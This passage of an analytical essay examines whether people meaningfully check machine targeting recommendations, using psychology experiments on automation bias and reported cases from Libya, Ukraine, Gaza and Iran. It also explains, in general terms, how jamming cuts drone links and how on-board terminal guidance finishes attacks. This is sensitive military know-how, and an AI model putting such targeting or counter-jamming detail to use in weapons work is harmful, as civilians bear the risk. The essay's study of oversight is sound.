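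The well-documented cases are also unrepresentative of war as a whole. Most involve air defence, where time is unusually short, and the victims were airline passengers or the attacker's own side and its allies. When an airliner or an allied jet disappears, other governments and airlines know it is missing and demand an explanation. Investigators may also have a flight recorder and radar tracks. A mistaken strike on a car or a farm building seldom leaves such good evidence, and the force that carried it out may never learn of the mistake.

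## What experiments show about people checking machine recommendations

In an experiment, the researcher decides when the machine will be wrong and can count how often people notice, which is not possible in an accident inquiry. Psychologists have run such experiments on students, pilots, radiologists and soldiers, giving them advice that was sometimes false. Someone who must approve an attack has much the same problem of judging whether the machine is right.

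People checking a machine's recommendations can err in two opposite directions. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or trust its lack of an alert, despite other evidence to the contrary. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it more reliable than one's own judgement. Automation bias leads reviewers to approve bad targets. Algorithm aversion leads them to turn down good ones, and it can also lead to deaths, for example if they reject a correct warning about an incoming missile.

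### Cockpits and missile consoles

The classic experiment is a flight simulation that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the set-up. Eighty students each flew eight trials of about eight minutes. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail, but said that the gauges and map were always right.

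The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. On six, it gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed 41% of these events on average, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Skitka calls these misses *omission errors*, in which people fail to notice a problem because the machine has not flagged it. On the other six, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, and students made *commission errors* by following 65% of these wrong prompts. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

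Even so, the students did better with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 without it. But the aid also introduced new kinds of errors. In the simulator every error counted the same, but in targeting a wrong approval may kill a family, while a missed target may turn up again the next day.

Professional pilots did no better in a related test. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit message falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Almost all of them shut the engine down anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that pilots were also likely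 to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not appeared. An officer may therefore sincerely but wrongly say after a strike that she checked the video.

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain studied the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that commanders can redirect in flight. When a new target appears, a controller may have to choose which of up to 128 missiles to divert. Sixty-four engineering students made a smaller version of this choice from a printed table, once with icons that ranked the three best options and once without. For half of the students, the briefing included intelligence that the ranking algorithm could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

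The icons made the students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate. Students made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right, but they didn't take longer to decide, so many of them probably never noticed a conflict. A paper exercise with one choice in each condition is weak evidence, but the designers became more cautious because of it. Their next prototype listed the missiles that could reach the target and left out the recommendation.

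Cummings and Mitchell had operators supervise several unmanned aircraft and found evidence of automation bias among those using "management by exception", in which the software goes ahead unless the operator objects. This arrangement requires less of the operator than approval does, and an operator who is not paying attention looks the same as one who consents.

### Random advice about whom to kill

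In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images in turn, each for about two-thirds of a second and each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, so its advice carried no information. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

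| | First study, 135 people in a laboratory | Second study, 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Initial identifications that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final identifications that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second study, people who started out clearly better than chance did worse than chance after the robot disagreed with them.

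These figures are alarming, but changing one's answer was sometimes reasonable. Suppose a participant is right 72% of the time and believes that the robot is right 90% of the time. When they disagree, either she is right and the robot is wrong (0.72 × 0.10 = 0.072) or she is wrong and the robot is right (0.28 × 0.90 = 0.252). If her belief is correct, the robot is right in about 78% of their disagreements, and she should accept its answer. The participants' mistake was to believe, without evidence, that the robot was good at the task. In the second study they rated it well above themselves, although it had introduced itself as fallible and they received no feedback on their own accuracy or the robot's. Targeting staff may get just as little feedback.

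People were less likely to defer to the robot if their first answer had been right, and they were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Making the robot more humanlike had only a small effect.

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task did not model real military target identification and want others to repeat the test with people who have relevant expertise. Participants relied on a fleeting memory and could not look again, whereas an analyst can replay a video. The studies are therefore most relevant to reviewers with poor evidence of their own, such as an operator who gets a blurred thumbnail and a few seconds to judge it.

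### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile from a few visible features. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. They changed it 23% of the time.

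The estimated rate at which participants switched answers after AI advice was 20% among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete novices are wary, people who know a little trust AI too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about the right amount.

This is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The curve counts all changes of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it measures reliance, not error. Very few people were at the expert end, with only 25 of about 9,000 answering both quiz questions about AI correctly. Participants also did barely better than guessing in the untimed practice rounds, averaging 2.65 out of 5, and someone who is guessing has little reason to keep an answer.

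Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had some university education. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the civilians in 9.0%, counting trials where the advice was right in the total. For trials with wrong advice, a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI estimates that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

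The cadets therefore resisted most of the bad advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may be the reason, but they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were not assigned to West Point at random, and the civilians had taken the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI errors widely known.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that people were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. That conclusion looks doubtful because the cadets' figure seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. In those rounds, a cadet counted as rejecting correct advice had simply kept a correct answer. The figure is based on 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%).

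### Soldiers who preferred a human source

Better evidence of algorithm aversion comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments with the rebuilt system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence of aversion, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. One of the researchers writes for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software.

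This experiment deserves more weight than any of those with students, because military participants used realistic software to make decisions about strikes. It is strong evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. The researcher writing for Carnegie complains that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence. The complaint is fair, because the best-known experiments involve undergraduates, gauges and engine fires rather than military targeting.

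But officers who are less willing to approve proposals are not necessarily better at telling good ones from bad. As an invented example, suppose officers approve 75% of the strikes that a human analyst proposes and 60% of those that software proposes, which shows an aversion to the software. If they approve 60% of both its sound proposals and its mistaken ones, their review does not separate the two. Civilians benefit because there are fewer strikes, but the strikes that go ahead are no more accurate.

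Soldiers can also be quite open to a machine's advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control simulation. They then responded to a dilemma on a five-point scale from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians, which would mean fewer deaths in total. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a human changed their answer. The adviser then recommended protecting the civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again.

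The dilemma has no correct answer, so the cadets' changes were not necessarily errors. The experiment also had no comparison group that answered three times without advice, so it can't show how many cadets would have changed their minds anyway. The robot and human advisers had nearly equal influence, although the human group had only 21 cadets, which makes the comparison imprecise. Some of what looks like deference to machines may therefore be ordinary deference to advisers. Very few cadets wrote that they were just following their adviser. Most gave moral reasons, such as the number of lives saved or the duty of soldiers to bear the risk, so a commander who read only their explanations might not have realised how far the latest advice had moved them.

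### Experts and language models

Evidence from medicine suggests that expertise only partly solves the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

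| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' success rate when the machine's suggestions were right, but more than doubled it when they were wrong. An army that judged its reviewers by their results when the machine was right would therefore see little reason to pay for experienced ones. Yet even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labelled cases wrong, although they had the images in front of them.

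Systems that use language models may make this worse, because fluent prose can sound more certain than the evidence warrants. The same review calls this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly, and none of the experiments with military participants described here isolates the effect of language-model advice. Armies are therefore adopting tools that summarise intelligence and suggest options in confident prose without good evidence of how well officers catch the tools' mistakes.

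### Which remedies work

Researchers have proposed many ways to help people catch a machine's errors but have tested few of them on anything like targeting.

| Remedy | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer | Skitka: 48 students alone, 48 pairs | No significant effect on either kind of error |
| Instruction or on-screen prompt to verify | Skitka, same experiment | No significant effect |
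| Training about omission and commission errors | Skitka, same experiment | Wrong prompts followed fell from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6; missed events did not fall |
| Telling pilots they will be accountable | Mosier and colleagues | No significant effect |
| Explanations of the advice | *Black Box Warfare* | Less algorithm aversion |
| Statement that the adviser is well tested | Horowitz and Kahn; Kahn and colleagues | People followed its advice more often |
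| Judging before seeing the advice | Used in several experiments, but without a comparison group | Many people still gave way |
| Forced delay or reflection | Proposed by Holbrook and colleagues, not tested on targeting | Unknown |

The reviewers' working conditions help explain why the second one failed. Both students watched the same screen, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. As in the earlier calculations about dependent checks, two people who share a source and a distraction don't provide two independent checks. Skitka's result is a good reason to distrust a second signature based on the same display, but it is much weaker evidence about a reviewer with a separate source and no other task.

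Telling students that they must verify each prompt had no significant effect. Students who were taught what errors people make when they over-rely on automated aids, and why, made about a third fewer commission errors, but they still followed 43% of the wrong prompts. Training had no effect on omissions, perhaps because a person can check a prompt when it appears but must stay constantly vigilant to notice that one is missing.

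Explanations and assurances change how much people trust a machine, which helps only if their trust moves closer to the machine's actual reliability. In the Israeli study, explanations made officers less averse to the software, which is an improvement if its proposals are sound but dangerous if they are not. The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having undergone "extensive testing" as when it was described as still in training. The experimenters had made both versions wrong equally often, so a false assurance worked as well as a true one would have, although Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. A confidence score on a targeting screen could mislead officers in the same way.

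Asking reviewers to record their own judgement first is sensible, but it doesn't protect that judgement if they can change it later. Holbrook's participants all gave their own answers before the robot replied, and could still change them. A stricter procedure would keep both answers and send every disagreement to a third person who has other evidence. Even this works only if the first judgement is independent, and long exposure to the software may make it less so. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it.

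Delay has a similar limit. Holbrook's participants could study the unmarked image for as long as they liked, but it contained no trace of the missing symbol. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that forced people to think for themselves reduced overtrust. When someone is reviewing a target, a pause would probably help most if they used it to get another camera angle or telephone someone nearby.

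A more radical remedy is to show information without a recommendation, as the Tomahawk designers did. Cummings and Guerlain cite a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which pilots did better with accurate advice than with no aid, but worse when the advice was wrong. The researchers recommended that, unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should display the state of the aircraft and leave the choice of action to the pilot. Targeting software designed this way would mark vehicles on a map without ranking them for attack. Armies would lose some of the speed they buy such systems for.

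### How well the results transfer to combat

No lives depend on the decisions in these experiments, and higher stakes could make reviewers more or less careful. The Israeli officers were most averse to the software when many civilians were at risk, which suggests that concern for others makes people more careful. Fear for oneself may make them less careful, as it may have done with the Patriot crew who thought a missile was coming towards them. Researchers can't reproduce that fear in an experiment because no ethics committee would allow it.

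Soldiers are often short of sleep, unlike most participants in experiments. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* examined people looking for undersea threats, with and without software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their performance at times of day when they were alert. When they were tired, their performance with the software did not get worse, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A tired operator may therefore express more certainty to a commander than the evidence justifies.

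Rank and accountability are harder to simulate. A student who rejects a machine's recommendation in an experiment doesn't have to explain the decision to a colonel who wants more targets by evening. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference, although pilots who *felt* accountable checked more and made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility could improve checking, or conscientious people could be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army's procedures may require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Staff who then approve a bad target are following orders, so training them about bias would not help much.

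Laboratory experiments are least realistic in how often the machine fails. The aid in the 1999 simulation was wrong or silent on 12% of events, and the aircraft adviser was wrong half the time. Researchers need frequent failures because they have only an hour or so with each participant. If a targeting system were wrong once in 1,000 proposals, an operator who reviewed 50 a day would meet one error about every three weeks, and an experimenter would need about 100,000 reviews to observe 100 errors. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate. Laboratory results may therefore overestimate how many of a good system's rare errors people would catch.

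A lower catch rate need not mean more wrongful attacks. Suppose one system is wrong in 10% of its proposals and reviewers catch half of the errors, so 5% of its proposals are wrong but still approved. Another system is wrong in only 1%, and its bored reviewers catch one error in ten, so 0.9% are wrong but still approved. The second system is much safer, even though its reviewers contribute almost nothing. An army using it could truthfully report that a human approves every strike and that mistakes are rare, and people might wrongly conclude that mistakes are rare because of the approvals.

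Most of these experiments also rely on the reviewer being able to see the alternatives. War on the Rocks (2026) published an argument that AI-enabled workflows can narrow a commander's choices before the commander knows there is a choice to make. In ordinary automation bias, an officer sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the computer recommends. If the software has already removed the others, even an alert and sceptical officer can't consider them. In the closest laboratory parallel, Skitka's students missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce, even though the gauges were on the screen in front of them.

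## What has been reported from recent wars

In reports from recent wars, humans lost control either because weapons picked their own targets or because officers approved a computer's suggestions within seconds. Armies hold most of the evidence, so it matters who is making each claim. Official documents show what a government or the UN was willing to say publicly. Named witnesses have reputations to lose. Anonymous witnesses may speak more freely, but readers can't judge their motives. Manufacturers have a commercial interest in what they say about their weapons. Wreckage doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but someone has to interpret it, and in Ukraine that person usually works for one side.

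### Libya and the Kargu-2

In 2021 many news outlets reported that a drone had hunted people down on its own for the first time. The story came from two sentences by the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya about an offensive near Tripoli in March 2020, in which forces backing the UN-supported government routed troops loyal to Khalifa Haftar. ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage. The panel wrote that armed drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops, and gave as an example the STM Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. It added that the programming of the autonomous systems let them attack with no data link to an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

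The word "or" leaves open which kind of aircraft carried out any particular attack. "Remotely engaged" suggests that people were controlling at least some of them. The second sentence describes what the drones could do, and a drone that only follows a vehicle its pilot has marked can also finish an attack without a data link. KPBS (2021), an American public broadcaster, noted that the Kargu-2 has manual and autonomous modes. The chief executive of its manufacturer told *Nikkei Asia* that it cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button, though he had an obvious interest in denying the story.

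The panel also wrote that Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties", but attributed them to remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft together. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, points out that the panel did not say for certain that autonomous systems killed anyone. The passage is an official record and good evidence that someone used these drones in Libya, but it is weak evidence about the mode they were in, because the panel cited no control log, video or witness on that point.

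### How jamming cuts the link, and how software finishes the attack

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone depends on two radio signals, one carrying commands to the drone and one carrying video back. A jammer near the target broadcasts noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken roughly with the square of distance, so as the drone approaches the target it receives less from the pilot and more from the jammer:

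Jammer's strength relative to the pilot's, at the drone ≈ (jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

Suppose both transmitters have the same power, the jammer is beside the target and the pilot is 10 kilometres away from it. When the drone is halfway to the target, it receives both signals at equal strength. At 500 metres from the target, the jammer's signal is 361 times as strong as the pilot's. The formula ignores hills, directional antennas and changes of frequency, but it shows why the link tends to fail near the end of the flight, when the pilot needs it most. Descending makes this worse, because a ridge or a row of houses may block the pilot's signal.

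Terminal guidance, or target lock, steers the drone through this last stretch. Once the pilot has marked a vehicle, software on the drone stores that part of the image and looks for the closest match in each new frame. If the match drifts from the centre of the picture, the software turns the drone to bring it back. When the link fails, the software keeps matching and steering until impact.

CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes such an attack under the commander Heorhii Volkov. A reconnaissance drone showed an enemy vehicle, Volkov ordered a strike, and a drone took off about 20 kilometres away. The link was patchy, but the drone stayed locked on and dived onto the vehicle. Other drones then confirmed the hit. A person had seen and approved this target, although the poor link may have meant nobody could call off the dive.

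Terminal guidance has become common. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that it reached short-range FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply lines up to about 150 miles behind the front, in 2026. Ukraine makes millions of FPV drones and tens of thousands of middle-strike drones each year, but Axe doesn't say how many carry the software. RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute, describes drones with this guidance as immune to Russian jamming. That is true of the link to the operator, which the drone no longer needs, but smoke or a decoy could still defeat the camera.

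The best-known hit rates come from a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Breaking Defense reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from between 10 and 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. An increase from 15 to 75 percent would cut the average number of drones needed per hit from nearly seven to between one and two. These are round figures from a war, not the results of a controlled trial. They measure whether a drone reaches its target and don't show whether the pilot marked the right vehicle.

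An army can keep the veto despite jamming. Some pilots steer their drones through a fibre-optic cable, which unwinds behind the drone and cannot be blocked by radio noise. The pilot can then watch and turn the drone away until the last moment, although the cable can snag or break and its length limits the drone's range.

### Drones that choose for themselves

Journalists often call all of these drones "autonomous", whether they follow a marked target or choose their own. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report, describes drones "independently targeting" with no human intervention "at the final stage", which could mean either. In 2025, drones called "autonomous" usually followed marked targets. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that such drones couldn't tell targets apart by themselves, and CSIS's *Ukraine's Future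 Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concluded that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and attack targets without help.

By 2026 there were better reasons to think that some drones chose their own targets. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview on a Ukrainian news site, cites a description by soldiers of the Khartiia brigade of the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. According to the soldiers, its software picks out a target using a stored library, locks on and steers to impact. It can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. Their account is better evidence than a sales brochure, but it describes what the drone can do, and it is unclear how often crews let it choose the target.

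In June 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, still called drones that search for targets themselves "the next step", as dev.ua's *Fedorov* (2026) reported. Just after losing his post in July, he told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested, in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot, but had not mass-produced it (Kramer, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, 2026). He was well placed to know, but he also said he would consider working for a company developing such a weapon. In October, military officials were still saying that people decide on lethal force, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026). His account and theirs could both be true if the officials meant normal operations and left out tests.

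The most dramatic Ukrainian claim is also the least well supported. In June 2026 New Scientist published an interview with Kokhanovskyy, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry, who said that around mid-2024 Ukrainian forces had sent ten drones in "Terminator mode" to kill Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar. He said that nobody could see the drones' video or contact them, and that "everything it sees will be killed", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds "if confirmed". The claim rests on one named witness speaking two years later. If the drones sent back no video, the unit could have learned of any deaths only from another observer, such as a second drone overhead, whose footage could help confirm the claim.

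Automation is further along in air defence, where it is less worrying because the targets carry no people. Fedorov announced in June 2026 that an interceptor drone had destroyed a Russian Shahed attack drone with 95% of the engagement automated. According to the headline of Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026), the operator supplied the remaining click. The percentage describes how much of the work was automated, so it doesn't show how much control the operator kept. If the operator looked carefully at the target before clicking to approve it, the remaining 5% included the most important decision.

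### The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia

Evidence about Russian drones comes mainly from wreckage. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a report for CSIS, concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian technicians found no parts that an operator could use to control it, but they did find a computer able to run recognition software. V2Us also appeared to choose targets independently and to fly in groups, using markings on the aircraft to coordinate.

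The most detailed case is a strike on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Ukrainian officials and experts believe that people programmed the drone to fly to the station, and that its software was to pick the exact target on arrival, most likely propane tanks. *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian exile news outlet Meduza, lists the grounds for this belief, which differ a good deal in strength.

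| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | No pilot steered by radio | Flight to fixed coordinates, or control by cable |
| A camera and an Nvidia minicomputer | The drone processed images on board | Whether it used them only to navigate |
| Stored images of the terrain | It followed landmarks | How it chose what to hit |
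| Code listing types of target | It could select a target itself | Whether the officials read the code correctly |

A cable-guided drone would normally leave a spool in the wreckage, so investigators should be able to rule out cable guidance. Only the last row distinguishes a drone that selects its own target from one that only navigates by itself, and Kramer relies on Ukrainian officials for the contents of the code. Reporters photographed Nvidia modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures, but the same computer could run software for target selection or for navigation alone. Meduza notes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

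These drones probably selected their final targets. The physical evidence is consistent, and similar wreckage had turned up before July. Ukraine has an interest in accusing Russia, but it also had a reason to play down the danger of such drones, because it was testing one of its own.

It is less clear whether this was the first such killing. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar told Kramer that it would be the first *documented* case of civilian deaths from such a Russian drone, but her report in April had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U. The statements are compatible, because "casualties" can include the wounded and "documented" is a higher standard than "likely".

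The deaths also do not clearly show a machine deciding to kill. People had chosen to attack a civilian petrol station, and the software apparently aimed at a tank there and failed to avoid a wall, so it did not select the student as a target. A pilot with a working link might have avoided the wall, or seen people nearby and turned away, but a pilot who shared the planners' aims might have hit the tanks and killed more people. Removing the pilot took away someone who could have called off the attack.

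Ukraine says Russia has tested these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026 and sent them in waves. There is no reliable count of how many Russia has used, and no hit rate for drones that choose their own targets. The 70 to 80 percent figure from 2025 does not measure that rate. Some of the drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, and the one in the fatal strike missed the station.

### Lavender and twenty seconds of review

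The reports from Gaza concern human approval of targets. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had taken part in the war. They described a program called Lavender that used surveillance data to rate how likely each person in Gaza was to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At one point in the first weeks of the war, it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. A related system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

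According to Abraham's sources, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it was right about 90% of the time. After that check, about two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence for each name. Officers mainly checked that the target was a man. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

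If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly on it. A reviewer who checks only the target's sex will remove the women but none of the wrongly listed men. One officer could review the entire list in about 206 hours at 20 seconds per person, or in more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes per person. The true number of errors could be higher, because the sample reportedly tested affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, and affiliation alone does not make someone a lawful target. However, the army did not attack everyone on the list.

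Abraham's sources also described software called "Where's Daddy?", which sent an alert when a man marked as a target entered his home. Sometimes the bomb fell hours later, when he had left but his family was still there. The sources said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant. An officer could therefore spend a few seconds on a decision that put a whole household at risk, using outdated information.

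The Israeli military replied that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. The military and the officers agree that the system exists, that it holds information on suspected fighters and that people approve the strikes. They disagree about whether it rates people and how analysts examined the targets. On the examination, the military cited its rules, while the officers described what they did in practice.

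Later reporting supports parts of Abraham's account. The Guardian found a recording of a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence colonel, the head of an AI unit, described using machine learning to find new members of a militant group in 2021. He stressed that officers made the decisions, but his description is hard to reconcile with the military's statement. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians, and the military acknowledged that its rules had changed that day. This limit matches the figure Abraham's sources gave for junior militants. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by an American air force officer, presents Israel's use of both systems as established fact, but cites a website's case study rather than new evidence.

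The 20-second figure still rests on anonymous witnesses. Several officers with direct experience are a good source, and it is hard to see why they would invent a story that incriminates them, but six people cannot show how every unit worked over a long war. In experiments, Israeli personnel were warier of software than of human analysts, so officers are unlikely to have approved targets simply because a computer proposed them. If Abraham's sources are right, the orders and the pressure to produce targets probably did more than automation bias to shorten the reviews.

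### Iran: 13,000 targets in 38 days

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, which combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify and rank possible targets. The Washington Institute adds that Anthropic's language model Claude provided a "reasoning layer" inside Maven. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports, citing Reuters, that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

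A fact sheet from US Central Command, which ran the campaign, gives a total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Press reports put the number for the first 24 hours at 1,000, including a Washington Post report quoted in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI had shortened processes from hours or days to seconds.

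Those figures work out at one target every 86 seconds on the first day, and one every four minutes or so over the whole period. It would be a mistake to read either as the time an officer had to think. Teams work in parallel, so:

Minutes of review per target = number of teams × minutes each works per day ÷ targets per day

If 20 teams each worked 12 hours a day, they could spend about 42 minutes on each target at the average pace and about 14 on the first day. Two teams would have four minutes per target at the average pace. The number of teams is not public. Staff had probably reviewed many of the first day's targets before the war began, as armies do in deliberate targeting. Reviewing targets early gives staff more time but risks relying on old intelligence.

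AI can save time without reducing the time people have for judgement. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that AI had cut the time it takes to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who learns about a threat sooner has more time to think. Cooper's "seconds" may refer to searching and sorting, though they would be alarming if they referred to approval.

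There is little public evidence about who approved the strikes. Cooper spoke of AI helping "our leaders" to make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", which implies that people decided, but he did not say what rank they held, what they saw or how often they refused. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the time for reviewing intelligence was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. His warning is plausible, but he is an outsider who did not witness the reviews, so it is much weaker evidence about actual review times than the testimony of Abraham's officers.

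The same uncertainty surrounds the strike that killed more than 150 people at a school in Minab on the first day, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. If both are right, someone approved the attack, but it is not known whether that person had any real chance to recognise that the site was a school.

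By July, Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. This stage is risky for any system that proposes targets, because false alarms make up a larger share of its suggestions when real targets are rare. Officers then need to reject more suggestions just as commanders are asking for new targets. Nothing published shows whether this happened in Iran.

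*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early use of Maven in Somalia and found increased civilian harm, and no evidence that the software had reduced it. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, which could have increased civilian harm, so the finding does not show that Maven caused the increase.

### Two ways of losing control

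Nobody makes an informed judgement about the target when a drone selects it or when an officer approves a name in 20 seconds. The officer does approve every target, which nobody does for the drone, but checking only that the target is a man is at least as crude a test as a munition's software checking for the shape of a tank.

Control lost through haste is easier to recover than control lost through broken contact. The drone's operators lack information because the target appears after they have lost contact with the drone. They can regain some control with a cable, a smaller search area or a shorter flight. The reviewing officer may have the information a few clicks away but lack the time or permission to use it. A commander willing to order fewer strikes could fix that the same afternoon, without hiring anyone or changing any software.

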